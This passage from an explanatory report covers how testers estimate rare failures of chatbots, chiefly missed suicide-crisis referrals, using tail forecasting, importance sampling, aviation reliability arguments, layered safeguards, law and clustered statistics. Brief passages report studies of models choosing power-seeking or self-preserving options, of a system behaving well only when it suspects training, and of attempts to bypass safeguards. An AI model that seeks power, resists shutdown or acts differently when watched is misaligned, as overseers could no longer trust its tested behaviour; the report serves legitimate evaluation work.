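The line underestimated the worst-message risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal did so in 72%. The log-normal did especially badly on the share of messages above a threshold, because moderately underestimating the extreme scores leads to vastly underestimating how many messages reach that threshold.

An average log error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the line's forecasts of worst-message risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of those large errors probably involved very small probabilities, since forecasts and actual values differed by less than two percentage points on average. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the line's average log error by 0.68 and the log-normal's by only 0.08. In forecasts of the worst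 of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what a crisis tester would do, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per query, and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts had an average log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were large enough that this meant an average error of 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. This version needs only the text of the replies, so an outside tester could use it on a commercial chatbot.

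Estimating q this way still takes a lot of sampling, and a query that never fails in 100 attempts gets an estimated q of zero, which has no usable score. When fewer than ten queries on a topic had failed, Jones and colleagues increased the sample to 500 responses per query. To reduce sampling, they suggest dropping queries once early results show they are unlikely to be among the worst.

The method also worked on inputs that were not designed to provoke a failure. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions assigning Claude different jobs, such as health assistant, and forecast how often it would choose an option that gained it power or kept it running. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it writes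 freely.

The study's forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. A week of suicide-related conversations on ChatGPT is 1,200 times the size of a test set of 1,000, and a year of them is over 60,000 times the size.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of message

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) reports that the straight-line method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error, but can predict too few when the test set lacks a rare kind of message with a high failure rate. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the detailed analysis in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

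The method over-predicts because it estimates a score's rarity from its rank. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score and the tenth highest as one in 100, a tenfold difference in rarity. But the highest score in a random sample is usually rarer than its rank implies. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true rarity is about one in 1,800 for the highest score and one in 105 for the tenth highest, a 17-fold difference. The line therefore climbs too fast, because the method assigns the rise in score between them to a tenfold change in rarity when it took a 17-fold change.

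The trend may also change among messages rarer than those tested. The forecast will be too high if scores level off and too low if they climb faster.

A missing kind of message is more serious. If it makes up a share ε of all messages, the chance that a test of M messages contains none while a deployment of N contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Suppose one trigger in 5,000 is of a kind that the chatbot misses half the time. A test of 1,000 triggers has an 82% chance of including none of this kind, but 100,000 triggers in real use would include about 20. If the test included none and gave the scores in the earlier example, the tester would forecast a 16% failure rate for the worst of the 100,000, when those 20 or so each fail 50% of the time. A more flexible curve would not help, because the test has no data on the missing kind.

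Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts could be far too low with real prompts. They gave eleven open models prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

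Forty-four prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used, and larger tests gave different results. For a similar score on one of the same models, the average forecast for a deployment ten times the size of the test was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. With 5,000 test prompts, four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum examined, including reply length and toxicity, gave forecasts that were too high on average. Forecasts from tests of that size do usually seem to be too high, but a tester with a few hundred triggers shouldn't rely on this as a safety margin.

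Checking the shape of the curve takes far more messages than fitting the line. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) had four open models complete prompts and scored the replies for toxicity. The tail index describes how quickly extreme scores become rarer, and it is zero for the shape that the straight line assumes. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, disturbing one model's input appeared to change its index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard test of fit. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts for each. After Zhou converted the toxicity scores to log-odds, the index was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models. This offers weak support for the straight line, because the scores measure the toxicity of single replies and not the chance of failure on each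 message.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of messages into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. To keep the model from becoming riskier, they block adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a message's score. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. Earlier runs on those prompts had ruined the models, which mostly replied with asterisks. All the tests used kinds of message that the training had included, so they don't show whether the method works for a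 kind of trigger that nobody has collected.

### Forecasting for new wordings

Angell and colleagues forecast risk on untested queries without extending a line. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model write 25 paraphrases of each, and estimated the failure probability of all 7,725 by importance sampling. A random 30% served as the test set and the rest as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

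1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of test queries fail more than a tenth of the time, a set of 100 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one that fails that often. The forecasts were close to what Angell and colleagues found in the other 70%.

This was a fairly easy test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and almost every request must have had paraphrases in both, because the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request fell in the same set is about one in 7,500. The result shows that a tester can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but new situations may be harder. The formula also cannot forecast anything worse than the test contained. If no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, however large n is. Jones and colleagues need a straight line to forecast beyond that limit. They used a fixed sentence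 as a stand-in for most of their failure probabilities, but the estimates from Angell and colleagues, which take less compute, could replace it.

### Searching for the inputs that fail

Another approach is importance sampling on the inputs, which most often picks those that are likely to cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply it to models that are right at least 99.9% of the time. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate by direct sampling, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, takes about 10 million trials.

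Kim and colleagues tested models on arithmetic word problems generated from nine templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Each template produces about 100,000 equally likely problems. Failures clustered heavily around specific values. On one template, 82% of a model's errors came from problems in which one fraction was 2/7. On another, 86% of a different model's errors came from problems in which a quantity of water was 1.

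They find such clusters with the cross-entropy method. It starts by choosing every value for every blank with equal probability and collects the problems that fail. Each failure gets a weight w = P/Q, where P is the problem's probability in the original mix and Q its probability under the current sampling scheme. The new probability of value j in a blank is

Σ w over failures with value j ÷ Σ w over all failures.

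The method moves the probabilities a tenth of the way from their old values to the new ones and repeats this ten times. It then mixes in some of the original distribution so that no problem becomes too unlikely to appear, and reweights the failures to estimate the true failure rate.

The search typically reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of between one and 20 compared with direct sampling, and by a factor of 156 in the best case. The researchers defined a failure as a wrong answer by majority vote among several responses to the same problem, and the gain depended on how many responses were included. The 156-fold gain came with votes among 16 responses. For the same model and template, votes among four gave almost no gain, because more of the failures were chance errors scattered across the problems. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well with single responses,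 which are what someone in a crisis gets from a chatbot.

Conversation also has no list of blanks to fill. A tester could make one from the features in a designed test set, such as directness, age and position in the conversation, and search for the combinations on which the chatbot fails. But two messages with the same features can have very different failure probabilities. The weights also require P, the frequency of each combination in real use. The researchers set P in the arithmetic problems, but nobody knows, for example, what share of triggers comes from teenagers who hint at a plan late in a conversation. Without these frequencies, a tester can't use the search to estimate a miss rate. A developer with a large random sample of real conversations could avoid this problem by searching within the sample, where each conversation has a known weight.

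*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that doesn't need blanks and reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events, each contained in the last. It then multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so three steps with a 10% chance each reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The search uses a model's learned representations of its inputs to judge which inputs are closer to failure. In an experiment on attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards, the average error was 2.6% when the adversarial share was at least one in 1,000, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. A version for crisis messages would still need a starting sample that matched real use.

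### Whether the test messages match the real ones

Every forecast here assumes that the test messages are a random sample from the same population as future messages. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and hope that past queries or a small public trial will be representative enough. They acknowledge that a trial cannot capture later changes in what users write. Parulekar and Liu warn that such changes can make rare failures much more common.

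Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect in the password game. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment contained the others, the forecast's typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000. They also proved that two populations of messages can be almost identical by common measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount among the rarest, highest-scoring messages. A tester therefore can't justify the assumption by showing that test messages and real ones look alike overall.

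If the tester can put an upper limit on the difference between the test and real use, the forecast can allow for it. Suppose messages above any given high score are at most ten times as common in use as in the test. The tester can then cover the gap by forecasting for ten times as many messages. In the earlier example, this raises the figure for a million triggers from 29% to 44%. However, it is difficult to find evidence for the factor of ten.

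For crisis messages, a designed test set does not meet the assumption. Crisis messages taken from recent real conversations come closest, but they have to be found with a filter. If the filter and the chatbot both do badly on indirect wording, the filter will miss the rare messages the chatbot fails on most often, and the forecast will be too low.

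## The case that testing alone cannot establish reliability

Forecasts from test results depend on future safety-critical messages resembling the tested ones, and a test cannot show that they will. Some engineers and AI researchers go further and argue that when failures must be extremely rare, no feasible amount of testing can show that a system is reliable, even if it passes every trial. They would also rely on how the developer built the system, on separate safeguards, and on what happens after release.

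### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

The argument comes from aviation, where critical systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

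In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

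Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

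Finding and fixing bugs improves reliability more slowly over time because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one. Nor can a developer assume this about a chatbot retrained after it failed to act on a safety-critical message.

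### How much a prior belief can help

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and the program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

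The program therefore has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running another million hours without one is only 0.1%.

If every miss rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing and a chatbot passes n triggers without a miss, the chance that it will pass all of the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After passing 3,000 triggers, it has an even chance of passing 3,000 more. Its chance of passing the next 1.2 million, about a week's worth for ChatGPT, is 0.25%.

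A more favourable starting belief reduces the testing needed. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 0.1%. If the tester starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely, this takes about 3,000 triggers without a miss. If the tester starts as confident as 2,000 of those triggers would have made them, it takes only another 1,000. But that tester was already 86% sure before the test, and has to explain what evidence replaces the first 2,000 triggers.

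In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, and an observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One starting belief that leads to this conclusion already puts the chance at 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

A developer might justify a strong starting belief by pointing to earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For five earlier models, this gives 6/7, or 86%, about the confidence that the tester needed. But the developer would have to show that all five met the target and that the new model is similar enough to them for their record to count. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure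 similarity between software products.

### Why a crisis target is easier to test

A target of one miss in 1,000 for crisis referral is far less demanding than the target for the flight system in Butler and Finelli's calculation. That system handles ten inputs a second, so it may fail on only about three inputs in a million billion. A tester can show a miss rate below one in 1,000 with about 3,000 triggers, which a chatbot can answer in a few hours.

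Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that rarely receives an input and is quick to test. They calculated the average time to the first failure for the same one-in-a-billion target, if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| How often the system receives an input in use | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
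| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They excluded the slower systems because they were studying software that controls equipment continuously. Crisis referral is closer to the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which has to act only when something else has gone wrong. For such systems, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring the probability of failure on demand, and the miss rate is one such measure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

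The reply depends on whether one miss in 1,000 is good enough. At ChatGPT's scale, that rate would mean about 1,200 misses a week. If OpenAI instead wanted at most a 10% chance of any miss in a year, with 1.2 million people each sending one trigger a week, the miss rate would have to be below about 1.7 in a billion. To show that, a tester would need about 1.8 billion triggers without a miss, or 28 years' worth of real ones. A missed referral is much less likely to kill someone than a catastrophic failure in flight, so a target of one miss in 1,000 seems defensible. But someone has to decide how many misses are acceptable, because a test can't determine that.

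Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Other writers had credited them with setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set one, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the test setup was sound and whether it judged the results correctly.

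Those doubts limit what a larger sample can add. Suppose a tester is 97% sure that the miss rate is below 0.1%, provided the test is sound, and 95% sure that the test is sound. If the tester places no confidence in an unsound test, overall confidence is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. Further trials could raise it to 95% but no higher. To go higher, the tester would need stronger evidence that the triggers are representative and the labels are correct.

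### Inputs that nobody has found

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, makes a related argument about catastrophic behaviour in AI, which it defines as behaviour that must never occur. Developers usually guard against such behaviour by searching for inputs that cause it and training the model until it handles those inputs safely. The center argues that this can't give confidence about the inputs the search missed. There are far too many possible inputs to check, and users may try things the testers never considered or search harder than the testers did. An intelligent system might also behave well when it suspects it is being trained.

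This argument is stronger against searching for failures than against random sampling. If testers look for bad responses where they expect them and find none, they cannot calculate from that how often the chatbot fails elsewhere. Testing a random sample of real triggers lets them put an upper limit on the share of all triggers, including kinds they have never seen, that the chatbot handles badly. But the sample may still contain no examples of a rare kind that the chatbot handles badly, and the same gap can make forecasts too low.

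The center proposes estimating the risk from the model's internal workings. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which can be calculated even though no tester could ever find an example. The center acknowledges that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments. It also describes a case where a simple version of the approach goes badly wrong. A network computes the same hard-to-predict quantity twice and checks that the results match. They always do, but the method treats them as unrelated coin flips and estimates that they match half the time.

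OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026 similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution concerns OpenAI's alignment tests, but the same reasoning applies to tests of crisis responses.

### Safeguard layers that miss the same messages

If tests can't show that one mechanism is reliable enough, a developer can add another. In the earlier example, a model that misses 2% of triggers and a classifier that misses 5% would together miss only 0.1% if they failed independently. A tester could establish each rate with a few thousand triggers, so multiplying the rates seems to avoid most of the testing needed to measure the combined rate directly.

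Now suppose that 1% of triggers are so indirect that both layers always miss them, which means the combined miss rate is at least 1%. On the other 99%, the model misses about 1% and the classifier about 4%. If their misses on those triggers are independent, both layers miss another 0.04%. The combined miss rate is then 1.04%, about ten times the figure from multiplying the layers' overall miss rates. Improving either layer on the easier triggers, or adding a third layer with the same blind spot, would barely lower it.

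In general, if m(x) and c(x) are the chances that the model and the classifier miss trigger x, and their errors on any given trigger are independent, the combined miss rate is

Σ w(x) m(x) c(x),

where w(x) is again the share of triggers that take the form x. The result is higher than the product of the two average miss rates whenever both layers tend to do badly on the same triggers.

Software engineers have tried to gain reliability by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second for an hour. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during that hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

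John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams writing the versions share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. A chatbot and its classifier may be even more alike than these versions, since one company often builds both and may train them on similar examples.

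To measure the overlap, a tester has to run both layers on the same triggers and record both results for each one. With the miss rates above, a random sample of 10,000 triggers would give roughly these results:

| | Classifier catches the trigger | Classifier misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model responds correctly | 9,404 | 396 | 9,800 |
| Model misses | 96 | 104 | 200 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

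If the model and the classifier missed triggers independently, they would both miss about 10 of the same triggers, but they both miss 104. The classifier misses 52% of the triggers that the model misses, compared with 5% of all triggers, so adding it roughly halves the product's miss rate. If the misses were independent, it would cut the rate by a factor of 20. Outsiders cannot calculate this if a developer publishes only the two overall miss rates. Such a table could not be filled in from the audit of Ash either, because its psychologists skipped the conversations that the classifier had flagged.

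The tester can save some work by running the classifier only on triggers that the model missed. Finding 100 of those takes about 5,000 triggers. If the classifier catches all 100, the upper bound on its miss rate for such triggers is 3%, and the bound on the combined rate is 3% of the model's 2% miss rate, or 0.06%. But 5,000 random triggers without a joint miss would have given the same bound, so this method does not reduce the number of triggers needed. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about voting programs. Without independence, engineers have to measure the joint failures, which brings back the original testing problem.

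A small sample can also hide how often versions fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failures.

Layered safeguards are still worth having, especially if they work in different ways. A classifier that combines warning signs from separate conversations can flag a user even when the model misses the risk in their latest message. A permanent helpline link doesn't depend on detecting anything, so it remains available when the other safeguards miss a crisis, although users may stop noticing it.

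### Monitoring and the written safety argument

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend keeping the number of interacting parts low enough for engineers to analyse how they fail together.

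Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if engineers built an extremely reliable system, they would not know it was that reliable until after a great deal of use. In 2011 they suggested that some systems could enter service under less stringent requirements, as long as the decision was openly about acceptable risk. A chatbot developer could release a new version to a small share of users and check its responses to triggers before expanding the release. If 1% of ChatGPT's users got the new version, about 12,000 people a week would have suicide-related conversations with it. A miss rate of 0.1% would mean about 12 misses a week, and reviewers might have to read thousands of conversations to find them.

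A developer can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety argument, often called a safety case, which is a document setting out what the developer claims about the system and why the evidence supports it. For crisis referral, the claim might be that the whole product misses fewer than one trigger in 1,000 among adults writing in English. The developer could support it with a random sample of real triggers, and use a designed test set to check rare kinds of message that the sample barely covers. Testing both layers on the same triggers would remove the need to assume that the layers are independent, and monitoring would show whether the miss rate changed after release. Writing the argument down also exposes its gaps, which here include teenagers and people writing in Spanish.

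Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record on earlier products and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more. They also criticised the aviation standard of the time, which relied on good development practice instead of a numerical target for software errors because no method could verify such a target with enough confidence. In 2011 they added that there was still little hard evidence of how much such practices improved the chances of success.

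### What the law requires

The main laws on chatbots and suicide similarly require procedures and reports but no measured miss rate. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. A company may not offer one without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

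From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. That number can't show how many messages should have prompted a referral but didn't. A company that reports 10,000 referrals might have missed 10 such messages or 10,000, and some of the referrals may have been false alarms. The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation but offers no guidance on which methods are suitable.

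An earlier version of the bill would also have required regular independent audits and an annual count of how often the company detected suicidal ideation, according to a California Legislature analysis. Comparing that count with the number of referrals could have shown how often detection led to a referral. The count would still have left out every case the company failed to detect.

New York's law on AI companions, as it took effect in November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, but sets no maximum miss rate.

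In September 2026, California added a second law, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the existing duty to have a protocol and adds protections for users under 18, most of which take effect in July 2027. Companies that allow children to use their chatbots must refer them promptly to a crisis service when needed. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to connect to a crisis line. This is more flexible than the rule Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which was that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

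The new law comes closer to requiring tests. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company has to write a risk assessment for child users that summarises the results of any evaluations of the harms the law covers. It must describe its methods and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why it ran no other evaluations. But the assessment doesn't have to include a miss rate, and a company could meet these requirements by summarising scores on a designed test set.

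Independent auditors will examine the company's internal controls, processes and systems, and report whether it has followed its policies for complying with the law. They could find that a company followed its crisis protocol perfectly without learning how many children in crisis the protocol failed to detect. The public may not see the reports, because the state's attorney general can obtain them only for cause and must keep them confidential. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the June 2026 draft would also have required companies to assess the likelihood of harm using data from actual use, and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

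## How much evidence repeated and reworded tests provide

A score on a designed test set may be based on thousands of responses that come from only a few dozen situations, each run many times or in slightly different words. Testers disagree about what such a score shows. The rule of three applies only to independent trials. If a chatbot always gives the same result on a message, running that message again shows nothing about how it handles other messages.

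### The banner in ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 vignettes (short first-person descriptions of a patient) and ran each in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

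One result concerned the "Help is available" banner, which links to the 988 crisis line. For a patient with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 variants. When the vignette also included normal test results, it appeared in none. A peer reviewer asked whether other vignettes would show the same thing, so the team added five scenarios, for a total of seven. Each scenario had one vignette with clinical data and one without:

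| Scenario | Method in mind | Banners with clinical data | Banners without clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original patient | yes | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After losing a job | no | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After antidepressants failed | no | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts when drinking | no | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
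| Worsening depression, passive thoughts | no | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, or 18%. If the responses were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But 12 of the 14 vignettes gave the same result all 16 times, so most of the repeats added little evidence.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which describes how alike the results within one group are. It is 0 if responses to the same vignette are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 if each vignette always gives the same result. For the 14 vignettes in the table, ρ is about 0.83. With m responses per vignette, the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate, is

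1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 15 × 0.83 ≈ 13.

Dividing 224 by the unrounded design effect gives an effective sample size of about 17, which increases the margin of error from 5 percentage points to about 19. A symmetric interval would extend below zero, so the exact binomial interval is more suitable. For 3 banners in 17 trials, it runs from 4% to 43%. One run of each vignette would have provided 14 trials, so the other 210 responses added the equivalent of fewer than three more trials.

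Even this overstates the evidence, because the 14 vignettes are seven pairs, each about the same patient. If each pair counts as one cluster of 32 responses, the effective sample falls to about 13. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also cautions that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a first approximation. With so few clusters, the estimate of ρ is uncertain too. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard corrections to work well. The interval also assumes the scenarios were sampled at random, but the researchers chose them.

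One of the study's reviewers raised the same problem about the full set of responses, writing in the published peer reviews that if the variations don't affect the output, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times." Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that the 960 responses were not 960 independent clinical scenarios. Ramaswamy had told NBC News, in *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study* (2026), that the variations were designed to "produce the exact same result."

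### Which claims the vignettes support

The repeats helped establish how often the banner appears for each vignette. Ten of the 14 vignettes produced no banner in 16 attempts each, so the 95% upper bound on the banner's frequency is 17% for each of them. A single attempt without a banner would have given a bound of 95%. The study therefore found ten descriptions of suicidal thoughts for which the banner was usually or always absent, and OpenAI would have reason to investigate them regardless of how common such messages are.

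The evidence for broader patterns is much weaker. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, quotes senior author Girish Nadkarni as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk." The banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients with a method in mind, 24% to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% to the patient with passive thoughts. All the banners in the middle group came from the scenario about failed antidepressants. The study's table lists the thoughts in that scenario as active, but the scenario's title describes them as passive. Moving it to the passive group would change the three percentages to 17%, 0% and 39%. Because the pattern depends so heavily on one scenario's label, it is weak evidence of a general inversion. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers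 that they had found no systematic link between the banner and either severity or clinical data.

Clinical data also had opposite effects in two scenarios, removing the banner for the original patient and making it more frequent for the patient whose antidepressants had failed. Ramaswamy told Medical Brief that the first change came from adding normal lab results to the same words. But the template for the longer version also had fields for vital signs and examination findings, and a sentence saying that the results had just appeared in the patient's online portal. The 16 runs of each version are strong evidence that the two texts produced different outcomes, but not of which addition made the difference.

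The researchers ran each variant once, so it is also hard to tell whether the banner appeared in 7 of the 16 responses but not the others because of chance or because of differences between the variants. Running each variant several times would have distinguished the two.

### Spending a budget on scenarios or repeats

Suppose a tester draws k scenarios at random and runs each one m times. Scenario i has a miss probability qᵢ, and the average of its m results varies around qᵢ with variance qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/m. The probabilities themselves vary from scenario to scenario around the overall miss rate p. Call the variance between scenarios σ_B², and the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), which is the variance within scenarios, σ_W². The average result for a randomly drawn scenario then has variance σ_B² + σ_W²/m. Averaging over k independent scenarios divides this by k:

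variance of the estimate = σ_B²/k + σ_W²/(km).

More repeats reduce only the second term. Even with an unlimited number of them, the variance can't fall below σ_B²/k.

The design effect follows from the same formula. The two variances add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no result, and ρ is the share of that total that lies between scenarios. Substituting gives

variance of the estimate = [p(1 − p)/(km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

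which is the variance for km independent trials multiplied by the design effect.

With the variances estimated from the banner results, treating the 14 vignettes as separate scenarios, the same 224 responses could have given very different precision:

| Vignettes | Runs of each | Effective sample | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 17 | 19 points |
| 28 | 8 | 33 | 14 points |
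| 56 | 4 | 64 | 10 points |
| 112 | 2 | 122 | 7 points |
| 224 | 1 | 224 | 5 points |

A new scenario usually costs more than another run, especially if clinicians have to write and review it. If a scenario costs c_S to prepare and each run costs c_R, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest when

m = √[(c_S/c_R) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If preparing a scenario costs 100 times as much as running it once and grading the response, and ρ is 0.83, it is best to run each scenario four or five times. Sixteen runs would be best only if preparing a scenario cost about 1,250 times as much as a graded run. If ρ were 0.1 and the cost ratio were still 100, 30 runs per scenario would be best.

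Other tests of language models have also found high correlations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a set of programming problems. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. ρ was lower, at 0.26, in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, and 2,400 responses to 120 prompts had an effective sample size of 407.

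None of these figures comes from a test of crisis referral, and ρ can differ from one behaviour to another. A tester can estimate ρ in a pilot and use the estimate to plan the full test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) checked predictions of a test's precision made this way against held-out results. For a widely used set of software tasks drawn from only 12 code repositories, the public results of a handful of other systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new system.

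### Rare misses and clean runs

The two systems described earlier both miss 1% of triggers. One has the same failure probability on every trigger, so its ρ is 0 and running an old scenario again is as informative as running a new one. The other always fails on the same triggers, so its ρ is 1 and repeats add nothing to the estimate of the miss rate.

A test with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, because the results don't vary. Suppose a chatbot passes 30 scenarios run 100 times each, the same numbers McBain's team used for its questions about suicide. If ρ is 0, all 3,000 passes are independent, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1%. If ρ is 1, there are only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%. For a safety claim, a tester with no other evidence about ρ should use the higher bound.

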